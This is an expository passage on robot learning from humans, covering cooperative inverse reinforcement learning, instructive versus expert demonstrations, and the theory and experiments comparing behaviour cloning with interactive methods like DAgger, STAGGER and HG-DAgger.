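The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and reward parameter. With 100 world states and ten possible values of θ, it has 1,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts. In a general decentralised problem, the hidden state also has to include each player's history of observations.

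This reduction makes the set of actions much larger. If the human has three actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules for the human at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem may still be very difficult. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) set out to remove this exponential growth.

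The reduction also limits what the robot has to remember. In any POMDP, an optimal decision-maker can act on its current belief alone, without the history that produced it. Therefore, some optimal pair of policies exists in which the robot's action depends only on the state of the world and its belief about θ, which together form a *sufficient statistic*. If two different mornings in the kitchen leave the world in the same state and the robot with the same belief, the robot can act the same way after both.

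In an optimal policy pair, the human's action depends on the state, θ, and the robot's belief about θ. The human can track that belief because both players see the same history. The human therefore takes account of what the robot already knows, and has no reason to repeat a lesson that would leave the robot's belief unchanged.

### Acting on the average once the lessons are over

In robotics, a person often demonstrates a task and then leaves the robot to do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as an *apprenticeship game*, a CIRL game with a learning phase, in which the players take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. The office game is a very small example, in which the human makes two items in the first round and the robot makes its much larger batch in the second.

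The robot updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, as the cooking assistant did with the dish, so what it infers from an action depends on the human's policy. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if θ is above 2/3, and one of each in between. A robot that knows this policy and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely and a mean of 1/6.

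In the deployment phase, the robot sees no more human actions, so its belief can't improve. The best it can do is maximise the expected reward under that belief. In the office game, the reward is linear in θ, so the expected reward of any batch equals its reward at the mean θ. If the mean is 1/6, the expected reward is 90 × 5/6 = 75 for 90 staples, 50 for 50 of each item, and 15 for 90 paperclips, so the robot makes staples. If the reward weren't linear in θ, the robot would have to average the rewards over its belief instead of using the mean θ.

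A robot that acts on the mean of θ can make a choice that no possible human would rank first. If θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the mean is 0.5 and the robot makes 50 of each item. A human with θ = 0 would prefer 90 staples, and one with θ = 1 would prefer 90 paperclips. But making 50 of each is worth 50 for certain, while choosing between those two options at random is worth 45 on average.

This rule applies only after learning has ended. While the human can still respond, an action that looks second-best under the mean estimate of θ may be the right one if it leads the human to reveal more about θ.

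### Paperclips and staples

The same game shows why an expert demonstration may not be the best one. In an apprenticeship game, demonstration by expert means the human takes the action that earns the most on their own turn. The expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all three actions earn the same, and the paper's expert makes one of each.

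If the robot assumes that the human is giving an expert demonstration, its best response is to infer θ by inverse reinforcement learning and act on the estimate. When the human makes two staples, the robot infers that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it responds to two paperclips with 90 paperclips. If the human makes one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

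A human with θ = 0.49 has a very slight preference for staples. The table shows what each of this human's options leads to.

| Human makes | Reward for the human's turn | Robot makes | Reward for the robot's turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 1.02 | (0, 90) | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | (50, 50) | 50.0 | 51.00 |
| (2, 0) | 0.98 | (90, 0) | 44.1 | 45.08 |

The expert chooses two staples, because 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 is the most that the first turn can yield. The robot correctly infers that the human prefers staples, but it can't tell by how much, since a human with θ = 0.01 would have done the same. It makes 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to this human. If the human instead makes one of each, the first turn earns 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each and the second turn earns 4.1 more.

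To find out which humans should do this, compare the totals for any θ. Two staples lead to 92 staples altogether, worth 92(1 − θ). One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51 whatever θ is. The two are equal when

92(1 − θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

At the upper bound, making two paperclips leads to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ, which equals 51 when θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. The human's best response is therefore to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while the expert does so only at θ = 0.5.

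Once the human acts this way, the robot should reinterpret the human's actions. If the human makes two staples, the robot can now infer that θ is below 41/92. The mean falls from 0.25 to about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still the best reply. If the human makes one of each, θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, with a mean of 0.5, so making 50 of each is still best. Neither the robot nor the human has a reason to change behaviour, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

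Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that in some apprenticeship games, the human's best response to a robot running IRL is not an expert demonstration. IRL is still the right method for the robot if the human demonstrates as an expert. But a human who knows how the robot will interpret the demonstration has a reason to give a different one.

The theorem establishes only that such games exist, and in this one the gain is small on average. Across all values of θ from 0 to 1, the expert's policy earns an average of 69, and the human's best response earns about 69.27. About nine humans in ten have a strong enough preference that the two policies agree. For the rest, the gain can be up to 5, or about 11 percent. No other method could add much, because even a robot that knew θ from the start would raise the average to only about 69.28. With three possible actions, the human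 can communicate nearly everything the robot needs, since the robot has only three possible responses.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even if those demonstrations earn less immediate reward. A proof about ideal players can't confirm this prediction about people.

### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

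In a larger game, the human can't check every possible demonstration and response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore developed an approximate method and tested it on the grid task with a simulated human. In the first half of each run, the simulated human steered the robot from the middle of the map. The experimenters then moved the robot to a random position and let it act on what it had learned. Because the new starting point was random, the robot needed to know about more of the map than the single best square.

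The reward was a weighted sum of features. Each feature measured how close the robot was to a point on the map, and θ gave each feature a weight between −1 and 1. Both players knew where the points were, but only the human knew the weights. With this reward, policies with the same expected feature totals earn the same expected reward. A robot that assumes the demonstration is an expert's therefore tries to reproduce the totals it observed, and the human can teach it by choosing a route with the totals it should reproduce.

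The instructive demonstrator picks the route τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the feature totals along the route, so the first term is the reward the demonstration earns. In the second term, φ_θ is the average totals the robot would expect from a human with this θ. The penalty grows as the route's totals get further from that average. The number η sets how much reward the human will give up to be informative.

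The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, one of the methods that assume the human acts as an expert with some random error. Under that assumption, a human who likes two areas will spend some time in each, averaged over many runs. The expert's route misrepresents this average because it stays in the better area, and the instructive route comes closer to it.

The experiment compared expert and instructive demonstrations for 500 randomly drawn values of θ, once with three features and once with ten. The main measure was *regret*, the reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred θ instead of the true one. The second, KL divergence, measured how much the routes likely under the inferred reward differed from those likely under the true reward. The third was the distance between the inferred and true rewards. Lower is better on all three measures, and Hadfield-Menell gives the figures in his thesis.

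| Features | Demonstration | Regret | KL divergence | Distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations were better on every measure. They reduced regret by about 98 percent with three features and 73 percent with ten, although with ten features the distance between the inferred and true rewards fell by only 13 percent. The robot could evidently act well without an accurate estimate of the whole reward function, which fits the weak correlation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found among the three measures. They interpret the larger improvements with three features as a sign that fewer weights are easier to teach.

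These results favour the instructive demonstrator partly because of the experiment's design. The experimenters gave the program the exact θ, the robot's learning method, and a value of η tuned in advance. A person with a joystick has none of these advantages. The robot still interpreted the route as an ordinary noisy demonstration, so the experiment measures how much instructive demonstrations help when the robot does not interpret them as teaching.

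A follow-up experiment varied λ, the maximum-entropy IRL setting for how competent the robot expects the human to be. At λ = 0, the robot treats the human's route as random, so it learns nothing about θ. At the other extreme, it expects a perfect route. Many values of θ have the same perfect route, just as every θ below 0.5 leads the office expert to make two staples, so the human cannot indicate which value is the true one. Regret was lowest at intermediate settings. A robot that expects some noise can learn from a route that no perfect expert would take, which gives the human more ways to communicate.

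### Agreeing on a code beforehand

The optimal pair of policies is the best that the two players can achieve if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since a designer can program the robot to follow its half of the plan but can't program the human. They suggest that the optimal plan might still help train people to be better teachers, and leave open how two independent players would arrive at compatible policies.

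The office game has a second equilibrium that shows the difficulty of coordinating. In it, a human who strongly prefers paperclips makes two staples, a human who strongly prefers staples makes two paperclips, and the robot interprets these actions in reverse. A human who values only paperclips (θ = 1) then earns nothing on the first turn and 90 on the second. Neither player can gain by changing alone, even though the ordinary code would earn 92. If the human's two items were worth nothing in themselves, the two codes would be equally good. But if the human uses the ordinary code and the robot uses the reversed one, the same human gets two paperclips and 90 staples, worth a total of 2.

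Hadfield-Menell's thesis reports the same danger in a different game, where the human must learn by trial which of several options gives the highest reward while telling the robot which to choose. The pair can learn as well as any pair could if the human uses the instructions purely as a code for what they have learned so far, but the robot's performance can be arbitrarily bad if it decodes them by a different scheme.

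A milder mismatch can be harmless. In the office game, a robot that wrongly guesses whether the human is a plain expert or a teacher loses no reward, because its best reply to each action is the same in both cases. Under either policy, making staples is evidence that the human likes staples.

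## Whether fixed demonstrations are enough

The T²ε bound for cloning and the uTε bound for DAgger both take the learner's error rate as given, so a designer can't use either to work out how many demonstrations the learner needs to reach that rate. *Physical AI* also cautions that DAgger's bounds don't guarantee good performance from a finite dataset. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead base their analysis on the number of recorded runs. They find that cloning needs far fewer runs than the T² bound suggests, and that in general DAgger needs no fewer than cloning.

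### Mistakes per run instead of mistakes per step

Suppose a designer must choose among B deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. The expert records n runs of T steps each, and the total reward for a run is between 0 and R. The older analysis first bounds the error rate per step at about (ln B)/n. It then multiplies this bound by RT, because a mistake at any step could lose the whole reward. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the factor is T².

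The factor T allows for mistakes that are spread thinly, one to a run, so that a tiny error rate per step spoils a large share of the runs. But a policy that goes wrong in a large share of runs is unlikely to match the recordings. Let ρ be the probability that a run contains at least one state where a candidate and the expert choose differently. That candidate matches all n recordings with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn). The probability that any of the B candidates is this bad and still matches everything is at most B·e^(−ρn). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that matches the recordings has

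ρ ≤ log(B/δ)/n.

A run with no disagreement earns what the expert would have earned, and any other run loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most Rρ, which does not depend on the horizon. This holds even though the expert drove the recorded runs and the learner will drive the later ones. As in the argument for the T²ε bound, both follow the same route until their first disagreement, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same whoever drives. Foster and colleagues call this perhaps the most critical step in their proof.

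If T = R = 100, with 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, then ρ is at most about 0.01 and the expected loss is at most about 1 out of 100. The older analysis gives the same figure as an error rate per step, and multiplying it by 10,000 limits the expected loss only to about 99. A policy that lost that much would have to err in nearly every run, and a thousand recordings would have ruled it out.

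This simple argument works only if the policy matches every recorded step, which training rarely achieves. If the designer minimises the number of mistakes and a fraction ε of them remains, the loss can grow with T again, reaching RTε. Foster and colleagues therefore base their main result on *log loss*. The log loss for a recorded action is log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave to that action. It is about 0.1 for p = 0.9 and 4.6 for p = 0.01. The sum over a run is log(1/P), where P is the product of these probabilities, so the policy with the lowest log loss makes the complete recorded runs most probable. If training stops slightly short of that policy, the added loss doesn't grow with T.

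The proof measures how far a policy is from the expert by comparing the probabilities P and Q that the two give to every possible run. The squared Hellinger distance, D², is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all runs. For a deterministic expert, the loss in reward is at most 4R·D², and log-loss training makes D² at most 2 log(B/δ)/n. The loss is therefore at most about 8R·log(2B/δ)/n, or 8.5 in the example. This bound is weaker than the bound of 1 from the simple argument, but it holds even when training is imperfect and the policy assigns probabilities to actions.

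Designers don't have to change much to benefit, because log loss is already the usual choice. Language models are trained with it, and *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes it as the standard objective for terminal agents. These are programs that work through a computer's command line and learn from a stronger model's recorded runs.

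### One policy for every step, or one for each

The bound still depends on log B, which can itself grow with the horizon T. If the same steering rule applies at every step, as when one neural network drives the whole way, log B does not grow with T. If each step has its own policy, as in forward training, and B₁ is the number of candidates for a single step, then B = B₁ᵀ and log B = T log B₁. In that case, what the learner finds out about step 40 doesn't help it at step 41. The table gives the resulting bounds for cloning with log loss, without constants. Rewards are "sparse" if their total doesn't grow with the length of the run, such as 1 for arriving, and "dense" if every step can earn up to 1.

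| | One policy shared across steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | R log B / n | RT log B₁ / n |
| Dense rewards (R = T) | T log B / n | T² log B₁ / n |

With dense rewards and a shared policy, the loss from learning on fixed demonstrations grows in proportion to T. Earlier work had guaranteed this rate only for interactive methods. DAgger's guarantee in the same units is uT log B/n, which is no better than the guarantee for fixed demonstrations once a single mistake can lose a full unit of reward (u ≥ 1).

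DAgger keeps its advantage in the right-hand column, where a log-loss version of it replaces R with u. This is consistent with earlier results for small problems, in which the learner stores a separate action for each state and step. Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that the loss can be of order |S|T²/n, where |S| is the number of states, whether or not the learner may query the expert, because some mistakes cannot be corrected. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (2021), Rajaraman, Han and colleagues added the condition that a mistake adds at most u to the loss. Interaction then reduces the loss to about u|S|T/n, while recordings alone still leave |S|T²/n in the worst case, which is 20 times as large when T = 100 and u = 5. They also found that recordings alone can keep the loss proportional to T if the expert follows the same linear rule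 at every step. Foster and colleagues consider the left-hand column the one that matters, since nearly all practical systems share parameters across steps.

Interaction can't improve on that column in general. Foster and colleagues prove that for any number of runs n, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or not, can lose an amount of order T/n, even though u is only 1. For example, two possible experts might drive identically except in fog. Each run has a 1 in n chance of being foggy from start to finish, and every wrong action in fog adds 1 to the loss. There is about a 37 percent chance that none of the n runs is foggy, which leaves the learner to guess which expert it is copying. If it guesses wrong, it loses T in each foggy run, or T/n per run on average. This is true whether the expert drove the n clear runs or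 labelled them.

The theorem does not rule out gains from interaction on particular problems. If the learner could drive to a valley that is always foggy, a few queries there would show which expert it had. Foster and colleagues construct such a problem and note that DAgger would miss the opportunity, because it never chooses where to go in order to learn. In another of their constructions, the run has only two steps, and the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the right second action is easy to learn whatever happened first. DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn to correct for it in the second, whereas cloning has to learn the complicated rule.

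### Walker2d and BeamRider

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure that must walk to the right, and on BeamRider, an Atari game with nine possible actions. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert always averaged 1, which corresponds to the sparse case. The cloned policy's shortfall was largely independent of the horizon in Walker2d and shrank as runs got longer in BeamRider. They conjecture that this is because longer runs contain more examples. In contrast, *To Distill or Decide?* found that cloned policies fell further behind over longer runs.

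In two further tasks the shortfall did grow with the horizon, slightly in a car-racing game and clearly in one where a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences need a more complex policy, so log B grows too, and Foster and colleagues found signs of this in the size of the expert network's weights. The experiments give less support to log loss itself. In Walker2d, training on squared error worked about as well, possibly because the two losses are nearly the same for the kind of policy the researchers used. All the tests used cloning alone, so they don't show how DAgger would have done with the same number of runs.

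Everything above assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's own. The experimenters ensured this by giving the learner a network of the same design as the expert's. Nobody can ensure it for a human driver, who may check a mirror that the car's camera doesn't cover. If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε₀ per step, cloning that minimizes the number of mistakes can lose an extra RTε₀, no matter how many recordings it uses. Log loss avoids dependence on the horizon only under a stricter condition, that some candidate assigns nearly the same probabilities to whole runs as the expert does.

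The results also weaken when the expert acts partly at random. The main term becomes √(σ² log B/n), so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Here σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the expected reward. If the expert can pass a tree on the left or the right with equal success, that choice adds nothing to σ². In the worst case σ is as large as R, so with dense rewards the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with T². In general, the same limit applies to interactive methods.

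### Paying by the label

This analysis counts a run in which the expert drives and a run in which the expert labels every state as one run each. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, object that the expert need not label every state in interactive learning. They count labelled states instead, and let C be the effort of giving one interactive label relative to that of recording one state-action pair. C is at least 1, since judging a situation someone else created generally takes more effort than recording one's own driving.

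STAGGER, a version of DAgger, uses only one expert label per round. Each of the B candidate policies starts with a weight of 1/B. In each round, the learner completes one run, choosing a candidate at random according to the weights at every step and taking that candidate's action. The expert then labels one randomly chosen state from the run, and each candidate's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to the expert's action. A deterministic candidate that would have acted differently therefore gets a weight of zero. After N rounds, the final policy is the weighted mixture from a randomly chosen round.

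The guarantee comes from the limited amount of weight there is to remove. Suppose that 30 percent of the remaining weight lies with candidates that would get a certain label wrong. The learner then had a 30 percent chance of erring in that state, and the label removes 30 percent of the weight. But the expert's own policy is among the candidates and never loses its original 1/B. This limits the chances of error, added up over all N rounds, to at most log B. The average error rate on the learner's own states is therefore at most (log B)/N in expectation, and multiplying by uT gives a loss of at most

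uT log B / N.

For the price of N interactive labels, a designer could buy CN recorded pairs, or CN/T runs. Cloning from those runs loses at most about RT log B/(CN) by Foster and colleagues' bound. STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. With R = 100 and u = 5, the two guarantees are equal at C = 20.

The table shows what each method needs for an expected loss of 1, with T = R = 100, u = 5 and 1,000 candidates. It leaves out constants, so only the relative sizes of its figures are meaningful.

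| | Cloning | STAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| Runs driven by the expert | 690 | 0 |
| Runs driven by the learner | 0 | 3,450 |
| Recorded pairs or labels | 69,000 | 3,450 |
| Cost to the expert at C = 2 | 69,000 | 6,900 |
| Cost to the expert at C = 20 | 69,000 | 69,000 |

This agrees with Foster and colleagues' theorem, because STAGGER needs five times as many runs, though only one label from each. Labeling the other 99 steps in a run would add little to the guarantee because the learner can't update its policy between them, and many of them may cover the same stretch of straight road.

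Li and Zhang assume that runs without labels are free. That is nearly true in a simulator but quite wrong for a real car, where 3,450 runs by half-trained policies would mean many hours on a closed track and many repairs. They also price each labeled state separately, though they mention that an expert who takes the wheel for a few seconds may supply a short series of corrections for less than the same number of separate labels would cost.

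Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated walking and running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 1,000 steps per run and trained neural networks as experts. When labels cost the same for both methods, STAGGER often needed far fewer than cloning to reach a given level of performance, and on several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many. The gains were smaller on the two easier robots, Ant and Hopper. For the two-legged Walker, they think interaction would be worthwhile even at C = 3.

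The comparison favours STAGGER in one respect. To count labels one at a time, the experimenters gave cloning its examples in order from consecutive runs. A budget of 400 labels, which they used for Hopper and Ant in a follow-up experiment, covers less than half of one run, while STAGGER can spread them over 400 runs. Cloning from recorded pairs sampled across many expert runs would have been a stronger baseline.

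### Starting from recordings and adding labels

Most designers already have some recordings when they consider paying for labels. Li and Zhang's mixed method, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every candidate policy that disagrees with a recorded action, then runs STAGGER on the rest. They prove it does not do much worse than the better of recordings or labels alone. The part of the guarantee that depends on recordings may be weaker than Foster and colleagues' bound by a factor of up to T, though Li and Zhang suspect a better proof would remove the difference.

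Combining recordings with interactive labels can also work far better than using either alone. In one example, the expert drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Now and then the car moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong action leads to a rest area. A driver who doesn't know the way out stays there until the run ends. The expert never enters the rest area, so cloning can't learn the way out from recordings and has to learn the right action almost everywhere on the slope. STAGGER starts with no knowledge of the cliff and keeps falling off, so it collects few useful labels. WARM-STAGGER learns to drive along the cliff from recordings and then needs only a handful of labels from the rest area.

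In a simulation with 200 cliff states and 1,000 slope states, WARM-STAGGER improved much faster than the other two methods at the same total cost when it started with 800 recorded pairs. When it started with only 200, it still had to explore the cliff edge first. On the MuJoCo tasks, it performed about as well as STAGGER at C = 1. At C = 2, it outperformed both other methods when given a suitable share of recordings.

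### When actions are continuous

Li and Zhang's theorems cover discrete actions, and the case for cloning is in effect limited to them too. If the expert steers at an angle of 0.3 and the learner at 0.3001, these count as different actions. A learner that predicts a real number will almost never match the expert's exactly, so ρ is 1, the Hellinger distance is at its maximum, and the bound on the loss exceeds the total reward. For continuous actions, what matters is how far apart the two angles are and how that difference develops over later steps.

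Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the horizon. For example, a 1-millimetre deviation that grows by 10 percent per step reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. This can happen even in a *stable* system, meaning one where disturbances die away quickly both without any control and under the expert's control.

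The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises their own system but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both systems but would fail to copy the expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the recordings well must destabilise one of the systems, where its small errors multiply. This result holds for every method that learns such a policy from expert data alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the environment. If the system is unstable even without control, no kind of policy can keep errors from growing exponentially in the worst case.

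More complicated policies can avoid this result when the system is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several on a system designed to be difficult. Ordinary cloning with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. Leaving the controls alone eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settles by itself.

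The other solution is to collect broader data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the expert's runs spread widely enough over the surrounding states. An expert can provide such recordings without answering any queries. DART, an earlier method that *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reviews, adds noise to the controls during the demonstration, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. The dataset remains fixed but includes some of the states that DAgger would have covered.

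For interactive methods, the definition of u has to change, since "one wrong action" is no longer a useful measure. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) gives a condition under which a deviation adds at most u times its size to the cost. A steering error of 0.01 then adds at most 0.01u, and the argument behind uTε still works, with ε as the average size of the error on the learner's own states.

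These are worst cases, and Walker2d, whose actions are continuous, showed no sign of them. The theorem shows that a low training error isn't enough to rule out exponential growth, even when the system looks well behaved.

### When no candidate matches the expert

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes, according to what the candidate policies can represent and which states the expert has visited. They assume unlimited data to isolate the errors that more recorded demonstrations can't fix.

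In the "easy" regime, some candidate policy matches the expert exactly, and cloning finds it with enough data. Foster and colleagues' results apply to this regime and specify how much data is enough. In the "hard" regime, no candidate matches the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits and the recordings don't cover. The loss can then grow with T²ε, so the designer needs an expert who can answer queries.

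The "Goldilocks" regime lies in between. No candidate matches the expert, but the expert occasionally visits every state that the learner will reach. Suppose the learner visits no state more than K times as often as the expert does. Its error rate on its own states is then at most K times its error rate ε on the expert's, so the extra cost of cloning is at most

min(TKuε, T²ε).

With T = 100, u = 3 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 3 if K is 10. Once K passes about 33, the limit is 10, the same as it would be without the expert.

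A designer with a good simulator can remove K without asking the expert anything more. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, runs the learner in the simulator to find out which states it visits, then adjusts the training loss so that recordings from those states count for more. Rajaraman and colleagues had already proved that exact knowledge of how actions change the state reduces the worst-case growth for small problems from T² to T^1.5. Spencer and colleagues suspect, though they acknowledge this is a guess, that the Goldilocks regime is fairly common in real applications. If so, further queries are less necessary than DAgger's popularity suggests. They also showed that the benchmarks researchers commonly used fall into the easy regime and that plain cloning solves them, so good results on those benchmarks are weak evidence of how well cloning would drive a car in traffic.

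Being able to ask isn't always enough either. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows that for tasks like the mountain road, where u grows in proportion to T, an error rate of κ in a single state can reduce an interactive learner's performance by an amount of order κT².

*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) compared experts with different amounts of information about the future. DAgger brought substantial gains mainly when the expert knew in advance how uncertain events would turn out. No policy without that knowledge can match such an expert, so this result fits Spencer and colleagues' account. With experts who didn't know the future, the demonstrations already covered most of what the learner would meet, and the gains were marginal, even though DAgger more than doubled training time with the simplest of these experts. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You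 Need* (2026) builds on Foster and colleagues' theory but considers noisy expert feedback. It argues for on-policy distillation, in which a teacher assesses what the student itself produces, as DAgger's expert does.

### What to measure before paying for labels

A designer can check most of these conditions on a small scale. For example, they can plot the error on held-out expert runs against the number of recorded runs. If the expert is consistent and the curve levels off well above zero, the policy class probably doesn't contain the expert's policy, and more recordings of the same kind won't help. Log loss is a better error measure for this plot than squared error. In Foster and colleagues' Walker2d test, held-out log loss tracked the reward a policy earned, while held-out squared error was sometimes nearly the same for policies that earned very different rewards.

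Held-out runs, however, don't show what happens off the expert's route. To test that, the cloned policy has to drive while the expert labels a sample of the states it reaches. If the error rate there is about the same as on the held-out runs, coverage isn't the problem. If it is much higher, the designer can measure how much the mistakes add to the total cost by having the expert take over after a sample of them and comparing the result with undisturbed runs. The bounds use the largest such increase, u, but the average is more useful for predicting the expected loss. A learned model of the environment may save some of this work. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) used one to predict whether a policy would return to the expert's states, and the predictions correlated strongly with the results of real runs.

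Timing the expert at both jobs gives C, which the designer can compare with R/u. But the bounds leave out constants, and u is hard to estimate well, so a direct trial with equal expert time is more reliable. Two copies of the policy start from the same 50 recorded runs. The expert spends five hours recording new runs for one copy and five hours labelling the states that the other copy reaches. Both copies then drive 100 runs alone. The designer chooses the method with the lower average total cost over those runs, including crashes, after adding the cost of the extra driving during training to the second copy's figure.

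## What people can supply when a learner asks

DAgger's analysis treats the expert as a function, π*, that returns the right action for any state. Li and Zhang added a penalty for each label requested but still assumed that the label was correct. A person may get it wrong whatever the penalty for asking. Drivers, for example, don't normally work out a steering angle in advance. They turn the wheel, feel what the car does, and adjust.

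### Steering a car that doesn't respond

In the example of the drifting car, the expert gave the label 0.5 to a position half a metre left of the middle. A driver in control would never need that number, because they would turn the wheel until the car started to come back and then ease off. When the learned policy has full control, turning the wheel doesn't affect the car, so the driver can't tell whether a turn is too small or too large.

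Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) had this problem with the forest drone in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*. The pilot could easily indicate left or right but had trouble judging how sharply to turn, and often steered too far. A policy that learns from exaggerated turns soon flies worse. The researchers therefore added a vertical line to the pilot's screen that moved with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would go if it followed the command.

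Reaction time causes another error. If the drone veers towards a tree, the pilot needs a moment to respond, and meanwhile the computer pairs new images with old commands. The drone received about ten commands a second, so a delay of 0.3 seconds makes each correction three images late. Ross and colleagues let the pilot label recordings at a third of normal speed. This makes the labels more accurate, but ten minutes of flight takes half an hour to label.

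Sharing control gives the driver some feedback, but the feedback is confusing because control switches at random between the driver and the learner. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) tested DAgger with the expert's share of control, β, starting at 0.85 and multiplied by 0.85 after each round. On average, the driver keeps control for about seven steps at a time in the first round and for fewer than two in the fifth. The car seems to respond late, so the driver turns harder, the car overshoots, and the driver has to correct the other way. Kelly and colleagues compare this to the oscillations that aircraft pilots can cause by overcorrecting. They add that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if either would keep it stable alone. A larger β lets the driver keep control for longer but brings DAgger closer to behaviour cloning.

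Letting a half-trained policy control a robot is also dangerous. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) found that the policies DAgger ran while training a simulated humanoid earned 80 percent less reward than the supervisor. A simulator can restart after a fall, but a real robot may break. In the drone study, the pilot could take over or force an emergency landing, so the data left out many of the states that lead to a crash. According to the study, DAgger's guarantee still holds as long as the learner can find a policy that stays within the region the pilot considers safe.

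### Labelling the robot's runs or showing the task again

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people teach better by labelling or by demonstrating. Ten students at Berkeley, who knew robotics but not these algorithms, taught a robot arm to push one of four objects at least 10 centimetres away from the others. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations for one policy and labelled 40 of the robot's own runs for another, in two rounds of 20. To label a run, they watched it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved. The session took about two hours.

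The policies that learned from demonstrations alone succeeded in about 60 percent of tests, and those that learned from labels in about 40 percent. Both had data from 60 runs, but the experiment did not equalise the time people spent providing it.

One likely reason is that the robot's mistakes put the arm in positions where it had to back out or change direction quickly. The students' own demonstrations rarely required this, so the labels described a more complicated behaviour. The other reason is that the labels were inaccurate. Five students gave five demonstrations each, then tried to reproduce their own movements with the labelling tool. Their labels had a correlation with the original movements of 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it, which means they account for about 5 percent of the variation in how the students extended the arm. Unfamiliar positions can't explain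 this, since the students were labelling their own demonstrations. The change from a controller to a mouse may explain part of it, although the drone's pilot also misjudged turns with a joystick.

Simulated supervisors did not have this difficulty. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, when the policy was a simple linear classifier, labelling the learner's states worked better than demonstrating. With deep decision trees, the two methods performed equally well. When Laskey and colleagues randomised the supervisor's label 30 percent of the time, both methods learned more slowly but still reached the supervisor's performance. Enough data averages out random errors like these, but it would not correct for a pilot's tendency to turn too far.

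The same paper proves that DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even with a perfect expert, if the set of policies it can choose from is too narrow. Suppose each run has three turns, and the learner can only choose between "always left" and "always right". Left is correct at the first turn, but one time in four the learner slips onto the right-hand branch even when it chooses left. On that branch, the expert would go right at both remaining turns. "Always left" therefore averages half a mistake per run, while "always right" makes one.

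If more than three-quarters of the initial demonstrations include a slip, the learner starts with "always right". It then visits only the right-hand branch, where two of the expert's three labels are "right", so every new run reinforces the mistake. More demonstrations would correct it. The no-regret guarantee still holds, because "always right" is the best fixed policy for the states collected. The chance of this bad start is one in four with a single demonstration, but less than one in a million with twenty.

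### When the human takes the wheel

HG-DAgger, which stands for human-gated DAgger, gives the human full control at the moments when it matters. It works as follows:

1. Train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let the policy drive while a human watches.
3. When the human thinks the car is in danger, they take the wheel and steer back to safety without interference.
4. Record the human's actions during this recovery, but no labels while the policy drives.
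5. The human presses a button to hand back control. After a set of runs, retrain the policy on all the data.

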